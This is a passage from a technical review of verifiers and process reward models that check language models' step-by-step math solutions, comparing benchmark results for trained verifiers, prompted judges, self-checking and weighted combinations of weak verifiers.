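A year later, PROCESSBENCH reported the opposite result, with small trained verifiers doing worse in the comparison. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 400 were solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each were to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Because models divide their work into paragraphs in very different ways, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to redivide each solution into steps of comparable size.

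The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could see a reference solution. At least three of them judged each solution, and the team added up to two more until three agreed on the same location. It discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Even these experts found the task hard. The first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark. The discarded solutions probably include some of the hardest to judge, so the benchmark may be a little easier than ordinary model output at the same level.

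The table shows first-error F1 for some of the checkers. The prompted open models wrote eight critiques of each solution, and the majority verdict counted, while the process reward models (PRMs) read each solution once.

| Checker | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Trained on rollout labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork, 1.5B | Trained PRM | 59.0 | 19.2 | 36.4 |
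| Skywork, 7B | Trained PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | Trained on human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 65.8 | 31.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 69.3 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
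| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted reasoning model | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The PRMs released by other teams scored between 27 and 42, below a general 14-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as a verifier. They did worst on the hard problems. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork verifier scored close to the general models on GSM8K, but its score fell by 50 points on Omni-MATH, whereas o1-mini's fell by 11. Skywork's scores depend on a cutoff chosen to give the best result on GSM8K, which may have lowered its scores elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues attribute the PRMs' weak results mainly to training on rollout labels.

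Yet the same table contains good evidence for training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when prompted to judge and 56.5 after being trained as a verifier on PRM800K's human step labels. The 72-billion-parameter version scored only 45.5 as a prompted judge, even with written critiques and voting. In this model family, good labels raised the score more than a tenfold increase in size did. The small verifiers of 2024 lost partly because most had learned from poor labels, and partly because reasoning models had arrived.

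Labels still matter a great deal on this test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, reports that its method improved on an ordinary supervised PRM by 9.2% and beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had many more step labels, was still the best overall. A verifier trained on artificial step labels did very badly.

PROCESSBENCH records which model wrote each solution, but its main results pool the solutions from all twelve models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote 254 of the 3,400 solutions, so more than 90% of the solutions it judged came from other models. GPT-4o and o1-mini wrote none. The reasoning models' high scores are therefore evidence of how well they judge other models' work.

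### Training without any labels

Most comparisons between a trained verifier and a prompted judge involve two different base models, but Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) built both from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained the verifier, a process reward model (PRM), without step labels or answer keys, so it had no outside information about which solutions were correct.

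The judge works as follows. It reads a solution and, after each step, assigns probabilities to a "+" for correct and a "−" for incorrect. The score for a first error at step *j* is

*S*(*j*) = log *p*₁⁺ + … + log *p*ⱼ₋₁⁺ + log *p*ⱼ⁻,

where *p*ₜ⁺ and *p*ₜ⁻ are the probabilities of the two marks after step *t*. The score for "no error" adds up log *p*⁺ over all the steps. The judge chooses whichever option scores highest.

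Suppose the judge gives the five steps of Tim's cable solution a "+" with probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.90, each assuming that the earlier steps are marked "+". The probability that the first error is at step 3 is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 51%, and the probability of no error is 28%, so the judge picks step 3.

For training, the model scores about 13 solutions in a row instead of one. Each solution carries a proposed first error, marked in the same way, and the joint score is the average of *S* over the batch. Since the model has already read the earlier solutions with their marks, these act as worked examples for the later ones. A proposal scores well if its marks are plausible in themselves and also consistent across solutions. The PRM makes the proposals, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

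E[joint score] + γ · (average entropy of the PRM's proposals).

The entropy term rewards the PRM for spreading probability across several locations, which stops it from settling on one too early. The constant γ sets the term's weight. With γ = 1, the PRM's choices became nearly deterministic within 400 training steps, while with γ = 9 they stayed nearly random. Gadetsky and colleagues chose γ = 3.

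Marks can also be consistent but useless. In early experiments, the joint score was high when the PRM marked the first step of every solution as wrong, or marked every solution as error-free. The final version subtracts a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into these two patterns. Once trained, the PRM no longer needs a batch and can mark solutions one at a time.

The first two columns of scores below come from this study. The last column comes from PROCESSBENCH, where Zheng and colleagues had the same 14-billion-parameter model write eight critiques and took the majority verdict.

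| Part of PROCESSBENCH | Judge, marks only | PRM trained without labels | Same model, written critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 69.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 41.3 |

Training raised F1 by 8.5 to 13.3 points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The trained and untrained models did not differ in size, pretraining or access to outside information, so these cannot explain the gains. The result resembles the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe. Some of the gain may come from scoring solutions in batches rather than from training itself. Separating the two effects would require testing the untrained model on batches as well.

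But the judge in this comparison is weak because it has to mark each step without writing anything first. When the same model could write critiques, it beat the trained PRM on all four parts, by 11 points on GSM8K and by less than 3 on each of the others. So on competition problems, training made a single reading nearly as accurate as eight written critiques. The two studies used different prompts, so the small gaps are not precise.

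Human labels still seem to help. The 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5, while the unsupervised verifier, which had twice as many parameters and was trained on the same solutions without the labels, averaged 48.4. The smaller verifier also had the advantage of starting from a model specialised in mathematics.

### Verifiers that reason and run code

A small verifier can also write its own critiques. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained verifiers that analyse each step in words, write a short Python program to test it, read the program's output and then answer yes or no. The verifier can change its verdict if the output contradicts its analysis.

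The training data came from only 7,500 MATH problems, and Zhao and colleagues put most of the effort into the labels. For each step, they divided the success rate of rollouts after the step by the success rate before it, rather than checking whether any rollout succeeds. A step counted as correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. If Tim's third step cuts the success rate from 70% to 10%, the ratio is 0.14, so the step counts as wrong. Requiring every step to improve the success rate gave worse results. The reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and programs. Filtering by agreement with a judge's labels, much as the Qwen team had done, removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

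On PROCESSBENCH, the 7-billion-parameter version beat every earlier PRM with fewer than 72 billion parameters. When several sampled checks of each step were averaged, it also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o. In late 2024, the best public 1.5-billion-parameter PRM was 25 points behind GPT-4o.

Part of this gain comes from larger models. The verifiers started from distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and learned from a 32-billion-parameter model how to write checks. They also use far more computation than a verifier that reads a solution once. In the study's fairest comparison, GenPRM clearly beat a 7-billion-parameter verifier that learned from the same data but gave its verdicts without reasoning or code.

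Running code catches miscalculations, but not a correct calculation that is wrong for the problem, such as Tim's third step, $10 × 80% = $8. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the checking between a conventional program and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The generator has to write each step in a fixed format, as one of about 120 operations applied to named quantities. The program repeats the calculation, checks the units and rejects any step that fails. The PRM then checks whether the remaining steps use the right formula and quantities.

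The PRM's training data follows the same division. It contains 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 wrong ones that the program would accept. To make the wrong ones, GPT-5.2 proposes a swap, such as using the initial velocity where the problem needs the final velocity, and a solver recalculates the result so that the arithmetic and units still hold. For each pair of a good and a bad step, the training loss is

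max(0, 0.5 − (score of the good step − score of the bad step)),

so training stops pushing a pair apart once the good step leads by 0.5. An ordinary PRM has to learn arithmetic and relevance together, while this one can spend all its training on relevance.

The program also saves computation. If it rejects a quarter of the candidate steps during a search, the PRM has a quarter fewer to score. More importantly, the program doesn't share the generator's weaknesses, so it should raise the maximum accuracy that resampling can reach. It rejects every wrong result in the calculations it covers, even one that the PRM would score highly.

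Zi and colleagues report a significant improvement in reliability, but the guarantee covers only problems that a solver can express as a sequence of calculations, which excludes most proofs. It also depends on a small language model to extract the given quantities from the problem first. In validation, the model extracted all of them in 95.2% of cases. In the rest, the program may correctly check calculations that start from the wrong facts.

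### Transfer from one subject to another

A developer who has no labels for a subject might hope to use a verifier trained on another. The classifier of Tyen and colleagues gives some support for this, as does the PRM800K verifier's success on Olympiad problems, although moving from one kind of mathematics to another is only a small change of subject.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a PRM on artificial symbolic reasoning exercises, for which a program can generate the step labels, and tested it on PROCESSBENCH. The average F1 rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The rise suggests that some of the skill carries over to mathematics. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored about 19.2 with a prompt alone, so these exercises cannot yet replace labels from mathematics.

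The same study tested prompted models on 100 of its symbolic solutions, each with seven to ten steps. The best model, Gemini 3.1 (2026), judged 94.1% of individual steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of solutions. The paper presents this gap as a sign that locating the first error involves more than classifying steps, but the accumulation of errors across steps may be enough to explain it. To locate an error at step 3, a checker must judge three steps correctly. With 94.1% accuracy per step, it would do so 83% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

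### Proofs by frontier models

PROCESSBENCH contains solutions by 2024 models, mostly to problems with a single final answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and kept 200 of the solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. More than three quarters of these solutions answer open-ended questions, so a checker cannot judge them by comparing a final answer with a memorized one.

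Fifty-two annotators graded the steps, spending an average of 90 minutes on each solution before the reviews began. They graded strictly, failing any step that used a theorem without showing that the theorem applied or that built on an earlier mistake. They marked 58% of the steps correct, but few solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions had no errors.

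| Checker | Type | Flawless solutions passed | First errors found | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 79% | 63% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted | 79% | 49% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 52% | 53% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompted | 81% | 26% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained | 56% | 28% | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 69% | 23% | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained | 44% | 26% | 32.5 |
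| Skywork, 7B | Trained | 18% | 5% | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 98% | 1% | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on PROCESSBENCH but only 37.3 in this study. GPT-5 found more than twice as many of the first errors. The trained verifiers had all learned from earlier, easier mathematics, so a drop was likely. However, the prompted models weren't trained as verifiers on this material either, and the best of them did much better.

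The prompted models and the trained Qwen verifiers may not have judged the same solutions. The published rates for the prompted models are consistent with 42 flawless and 158 flawed solutions, the full 200, while those for the Qwen verifiers are consistent with 18 and 82. If so, a single flawless solution would change a Qwen verifier's rate on flawless solutions by more than five percentage points, so the trained verifiers' scores are rough. Their gap to GPT-5 is probably too large for this to explain.

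Pandit and colleagues describe the trained verifiers as significantly worse than random guessing, which they put at 50%. That baseline suits a yes-or-no question, but here the verifier has to find the first error among nine or so steps. A checker that picked a step at random would find far fewer first errors than the larger Qwen verifier's 28%, so that verifier does have some ability.

The weaker prompted models failed by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 on PROCESSBENCH, but here it passed 98% of the flawless solutions and found about 1% of the errors. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as a general identity. The annotators rejected the step, but ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS accepted it without comment. Such a mistake involves no wrong calculation, so a checker has to notice that the general case was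 never proved.

Some smaller models did well when they had to label every step instead of finding the first error. On that task, gpt-oss-20B scored 70.9, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.4, and UniversalPRM-7B, a trained verifier, scored 60.3. But UniversalPRM-7B's F1 for finding the first error was only 26.0, partly because it marked few of the flawless solutions as correct. It might therefore be more useful to a developer who needs only a rough score for each step than to one who needs to know where a proof fails.

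The results also depended on the prompt. When GPT-5 labelled every step and the researchers took the first "no" as its answer, its F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. A ten-point difference between two judges on this test may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the models.

Longer reasoning helped the judges more than repeated checks did. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the step-level F1 of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9 and that of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by the smaller model made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that each step needs more thought than a quick check allows. Voting also cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time. GenPRM did gain from averaging its checks, but on easier problems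 and with the ability to run code.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better as judges and as base models for trained verifiers.

### Models judging their own proofs

Pandit and colleagues also compared how the three generators judged their own solutions and each other's. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to accept correct steps that they had written themselves. Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all correct steps, whichever model had written them.

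Whether a model caught a wrong step depended less on which model wrote the solution than on how hard the error was to spot. All three models caught the largest share of errors in Claude's solutions. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's low rate on its own work may reflect harder errors rather than blindness to its own mistakes. GPT-5 showed no special weakness on its own work. With three generators and 200 solutions, the study is too small to show much more about whether models tend to miss their own errors.

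Pandit and colleagues also found that, for almost every solution, the generator later judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when writing them. This makes them optimistic that a verifier might not have to be as strong as the generator it checks.

However, this comparison is easy for the check to pass. A generator that accepts every step it wrote judges as many steps correctly as it wrote correctly, so it does better at judging than at writing whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. If six of ten steps are correct, and the generator accepts all six but rejects only one of the four wrong ones, it has written 60% of the steps correctly and judged 70% correctly, even though it missed three quarters of its errors.

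## Experiments in choosing among sampled answers

In a best-of-N test, the share of problems solved depends on both the generator and the verifier. No verifier can help if all N solutions are wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right. Majority voting gives a baseline for what sampling achieves without a verifier. If voting solves 60% of the problems and pass@N is 90%, a verifier that reaches 75% has closed half the gap between them. Many published gains are instead measured against the accuracy of a single answer, so they include improvements that voting would have achieved without a verifier.

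Best-of-N results also don't show how the verifier chose, because it can rank solutions by any feature that correlates with correctness in one generator's output. Suppose a generator writes half of its solutions as neat equations, which are right 60% of the time, while its rambling solutions are right 30% of the time. A single sampled answer is then right 45% of the time. A verifier that always picks a neat solution reaches 60% without checking any step, but it loses this advantage with a generator that always writes neatly.

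### The first trained verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems to act as the generator. The generator produced 100 solutions to each problem, and a program marked each one correct or incorrect based on its final answer. They then trained a second model on these roughly 750,000 solutions to predict whether each was correct. At test time, the system used best-of-N with 100 solutions.

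The generator made only two passes over its training data. With more passes, the accuracy of its single best guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked early and then dropped. The generator had become overconfident, so its samples covered fewer ways of solving a problem and gave a verifier less variety to choose from.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a 6-billion-parameter verifier solved slightly more test problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter generator that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues describe the benefit as roughly equal to making the model 30 times larger. However, the smaller system generated 100 solutions per problem and ran the verifier on each. If all solutions are about the same length, that takes roughly seven times as much computation per problem as one answer from the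 large model. Some of the benefit may also come from sampling 100 solutions, regardless of how one is chosen.

With few training problems, the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues think it memorised the right answers to the training problems before it could learn what correct reasoning looks like. Verifiers with 175 billion parameters began to help with smaller training sets than those with 6 billion did, so a small verifier may need more labelled problems to be useful.

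Scoring the solution after every token, instead of only at the end, also reduced memorisation. This task is harder, and the verifier learned more slowly at first, but it ended up more accurate. Verifiers that score only at the end became similarly accurate when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

Accuracy rose as the small system sampled more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The resampling ceiling explains why accuracy should level off, but accuracy can fall only if wrong solutions are more common among the very highest scores than among scores slightly below them. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer makes the system less dependent on one extreme score. Voting worked best with the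 top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

In the experiment most relevant to small verifiers, Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification worked very well even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than a thorough check.

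This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The large generator writes more correct solutions, so its pair could win even with a mediocre verifier. A much smaller verifier remained useful, which is stronger evidence but has other possible explanations. The generators used a calculator, which removed many arithmetic errors, and a small model may be able to check the remaining reasoning in a grade-school problem properly. The 70-billion-parameter outcome reward model (ORM) of Uesato and colleagues seemed to check steps on the same dataset. However, one of the large verifiers in the GPT-3 study rejected a correct solution, possibly because the problem mentioned both "4 times" and "4 potatoes", which looks more like reliance on a surface cue.

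### Writing a critique before scoring

GenRM is the generative verifier of Zhang and colleagues that caught the error in Tim's cable problem. Besides learning by next-word prediction to write critiques and verdicts, it trains on correct solutions to problems, so the full loss is

loss on checking + λ · loss on solving,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. Some practice at solving made the verifiers better at checking on every task, but too much made them worse.

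For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the critiques. When writing critiques, it was given a correct solution for comparison, which the verifier never sees. Without that solution, keeping only the critiques with the right verdict worked poorly, because a guess between "yes" and "no" is right half the time. Training on several critiques of each solution also helped, probably because their errors partly cancel out.

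A verifier built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions. Compared with taking a single answer, this raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, where the verifier had no training and chose among 32 solutions. A verifier that outputs only a score also achieves much of the improvement, as the next table shows for the mathematics parts of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Both verifiers were trained only on grade-school problems.

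| Exam | Single answer | Verifier that outputs only a score | GenRM with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The critiques add 0.5 to 3.5 points and help more on the harder exams. A version that Zhang and colleagues trained to answer "Yes" or "No" directly did about as well as the score-only verifier, or slightly better. The additional gain therefore comes mainly from writing out the check rather than from training on next-word prediction itself.

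On MATH, GenRM with critiques needed about five solutions to reach the accuracy that the score-only verifier reached with 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. But checking each solution took more computation, because GenRM generated 32 critiques per solution, or about 160 in total, while the score-only verifier scored each of its 32 solutions once.

One solution to a MATH problem about writing a line in the form *y* = *mx* + *b* gets *b* = −23/2 instead of −13. The score-only verifier gave it 0.827. One of GenRM's critiques found the error, but the solution's average score was still 0.438, so many of the other critiques probably missed it. Best-of-N will still reject this solution if the correct ones score higher.

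Zhang and colleagues also compared trained verifiers directly with self-checking, although they don't describe it that way. On GSM8K, they prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to judge solutions it had written itself, using as many critiques per solution as for the trained verifiers. Trained Gemma verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters all chose among the solutions better than Gemini did, even though Gemini was the more capable model. This is good evidence that a small trained verifier can beat self-checking by an older model on easy mathematics, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from training and how much from using a different model.

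Two simpler tasks, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of the words in a list, separate these factors. The same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was the generator, the prompted judge and the starting point for the trained verifier, GenRM, so neither size nor model family could explain a difference between judge and verifier. After training on lists of two to four words, GenRM raised accuracy on lists of five and six words from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would achieve, and beat the judge. But a program wrote its training critiques by following an exact procedure, and most reasoning problems don't have one.

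### Starting from a reasoning model

GenRM was trained to write critiques using models that predate reasoning models. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) started from models that already wrote long chains of thought, and needed far fewer examples. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, is a process reward model (PRM) that writes at length about each step before marking it.

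The method uses human step labels only to filter the training data. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues. Khalifa and colleagues kept a check if it followed the required format, wasn't too long, and matched the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of the dataset. They then fine-tuned reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on these checks. Training the largest model took four and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

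So little data can be enough because the models could already reason about mathematics but did not reliably follow the task of checking a solution. When prompted to judge, they often solved the problem afresh, repeated themselves until they ran out of space, or failed to give a verdict that a program could read. Changing a few words in the prompt could move first-error F1 by 3 to 4 points. Training raised the F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by more than 70 points out of 100 on the two hardest parts of PROCESSBENCH. The untrained model had therefore barely functioned as a judge, and much of the improvement must come from giving usable verdicts.

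A more informative comparison is with a score-only PRM that Khalifa and colleagues trained from the same base model on all 712,000 step labels in the PRM800K training set. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points of F1 on PROCESSBENCH. When choosing among samples, ThinkPRM did as well or better at every number of samples on 100 MATH problems, and better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. A beam search with a 3-billion-parameter generator scored about 5 points higher when guided by the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM than by the score-only version.

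Step labels helped even when used only to filter the verifier's training data. Khalifa and colleagues kept 65,000 checks when they filtered by step labels, and 128,000 when they kept every check whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. The verifier trained on the larger set was clearly worse. This fits the controlled comparisons in which outcome labels let bad reasoning through, although here the bad reasoning is in the checks.

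ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it also did better than the score-only PRM on two other subjects. It led by 8% (about seven of 86 questions) on physics questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and by 4.5% (about nine of 200 problems) on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The score-only PRM also got worse on physics as the number of samples rose to 32, much as the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues did beyond 400 samples. A PRM from the Qwen team, trained with many more step labels, also did poorly on the programming problems. Together, these results suggest that written checks transfer to other subjects better than scores alone, though each test is small.

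Training also helped the verifier make use of extra computation. With the same number of tokens, ThinkPRM beat its untrained base model by 7.2% on part of PROCESSBENCH. When the researchers added a phrase such as "Let's verify again" to make the models recheck their work, the untrained model got worse after 16,000 tokens, but ThinkPRM did not.

Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it harder to rank several solutions that all look correct. ThinkPRM is also more likely to mark later steps as wrong once it has marked an earlier one wrong. In their study, the judge was the untrained version of the verifier and other models wrote the solutions, so the study doesn't test self-checking.

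### Choosing among one's own answers

The strongest case for self-checking comes from Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, in its version of September 2024, both to write the solutions and to choose among them. The method involves no training and no outside information, only a great deal of computation:

1. The model writes 200 solutions to the problem.
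2. It checks each solution 50 times. In each check, it rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A solution's score is the share of checks that it passes.
3. If the three best solutions score within 5% of one another but disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. Each comparison finds where two solutions diverge and decides which is right at that point. The solution that wins most pairings is the final choice.

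The table shows the number of problems solved. In the Flash column, the much cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash checked Pro's solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered each problem once.

| Test (problems) | Pro, single answer | Pro, majority vote | Pro checks itself | Flash checks Pro | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 456 | 428 |
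| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 119 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 84 | 95 |

Self-checking beat majority voting on all four tests. The most convincing gain is on LiveBench Reasoning, where self-checking solved 22 more logic puzzles, since the AIME has only 15 problems and the lead on MATH is small. Self-checking closed 57% of the gap between majority voting and pass@200 on the AIME, and 20% on MATH. Each result comes from a single run because the method is so expensive.

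One AIME problem shows how self-checking can beat voting. It asks how many triples of whole numbers satisfy two equations, and the correct answer is 601. Only one of the 200 solutions reached 601, while 124 gave 1. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks. No solution that gave 1 passed more than 36%, and the best wrong solution passed 76%. Theory predicts that self-checking should beat voting in this situation.

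Without the pairwise comparisons, self-checking solved 457 MATH problems, three fewer than majority voting. The comparisons added ten problems on MATH and ten on LiveBench Math, but only three on LiveBench Reasoning and one on the AIME. The model's main weakness as a judge is overlooking errors, and on MATH the three best solutions to a problem passed nearly 90% of their checks on average. A second solution with a different answer shows the model where an error might be, the help that models needed in Tyen and colleagues' experiments.

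Rewriting the solutions as proofs made a smaller difference. In a test on 60 problems, the full prompt rejected 14% of the correct MATH solutions and accepted 17% of the wrong ones. Without rewriting, the rates were 16% and 18%. Omitting the rewriting made a larger difference on AIME problems, raising both error rates from 7% to 11% or 12%, but that part of the test had only six problems. Checking pieces of a solution in separate conversations was worse on both sets.

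Zhao and colleagues also found that the verifier chose more accurately as the number of samples grew. Accuracy rose even on the problems where at least one solution was right, where they had expected it to fall because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that could fool the verifier. Their explanation is that a larger pool is also more likely to contain a correct solution written out without gaps, which is easier to recognise. This rise, measured up to 200 samples, doesn't necessarily conflict with the fall that Cobbe and colleagues observed, which began only beyond 400 samples and with a verifier that read each solution once instead of checking it 50 times.

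When the cheaper Flash checked Pro's solutions, it clearly beat majority voting on AIME and LiveBench Reasoning and beat it by one problem on LiveBench Math, but did worse than voting on MATH. Pro checked its own solutions better than Flash did on every test. Flash's independence did not make up for its lower ability in this case, but unlike the small models in the GenRM study, Flash had not been trained as a verifier.

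The full method generates 130 million tokens per problem, which cost about $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak solutions after ten checks reduces this to about $200, and using Flash for the checks reduces it to about $12. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview are also old models, both from September 2024, and reasoning models now do some of this checking within a single answer. Zhao and colleagues expect the same trends to hold for such models but did not test this.

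A later test with another model did not reproduce the benefit. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 100 solutions per problem from Llama 3.3 70B. It solved 78.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 78.0% for a single answer and 83.0% for majority voting. On GPQA Diamond, it solved 43.1%, compared with 42.9% for a single answer and 47.4% for majority voting. On two sets of MMLU questions, it did slightly worse than a single answer.

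Llama may be less accurate than Gemini at checking its own answers. The number of samples was also smaller, and Zhao and colleagues had found that the gains appear only with many samples and many checks of each. Researchers also tend to put less effort into tuning a baseline than into their own method. Whatever the reason, sampling many answers and having the model check them is not enough to reliably beat a majority vote.

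### Combining many weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested self-checking as a baseline for their own method, Weaver, which combines many verifiers they call "weak" because of their inaccuracy, not their size. It uses 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, some trained as reward models and others prompted as judges.

Among 33 verifiers, the best and worst differed by up to 37.5 points in how often they picked a correct solution. Averaging the scores with more weight on the better verifiers was up to 11.2 points more accurate than a plain average. Learning the weights usually takes thousands of labelled solutions, but Weaver instead estimates each verifier's reliability from how often it agrees with the others.

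To see how this can work, let *t*ᵢ be the share of correct solutions that verifier *i* accepts, *f*ᵢ its false acceptance rate, and π the share of all solutions that are correct. Suppose that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. The covariance between the verdicts of verifiers *i* and *j* is then

*C*ᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)(*t*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)(*t*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ).

The covariance can be calculated from the verdicts alone, without knowing which solutions are correct. Three verifiers give three such equations, and solving them for the first verifier gives

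(*t*₁ − *f*₁)² = *C*₁₂*C*₁₃ / (π(1 − π)*C*₂₃).

If half of the solutions are correct and the covariances are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, then *t*₁ − *f*₁ is 0.6, and the corresponding differences for the second and third verifiers are 0.4 and 0.2. If each verifier accepts half of all solutions, the first must accept 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the second 70% and 30%, and the third 60% and 40%. Weaver estimates these rates for all its verifiers together by searching for the ones that best reproduce the observed agreements.

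Each verdict then changes the odds that a solution is correct. An acceptance multiplies them by *t*/*f*, and a rejection by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). Take two solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Odds | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts (× 4) | rejects (× 0.43) | rejects (× 0.67) | 1.14 | 53% |
| B | rejects (× 0.25) | accepts (× 2.33) | accepts (× 1.5) | 0.88 | 47% |

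B has more votes, but the weighted method chooses A because the most reliable verifier accepts it.

The equations have a second solution in which every verifier is worse than chance, so the method has to assume that most are better than chance. It also assumes that the verifiers make errors independently, which is more doubtful. If several verifiers learned from similar data and accept the same wrong solutions, their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, partly because the verifiers share biases on hard problems.

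Weaver also needs a few problems with known answers to estimate π and to set the thresholds that turn scores into yes-or-no verdicts. Average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the problems, and 87.5% with labels for 5%. Discarding bad verifiers matters at least as much. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was 52.0% with all the verifiers and 72.7% without those that accept or reject almost everything.

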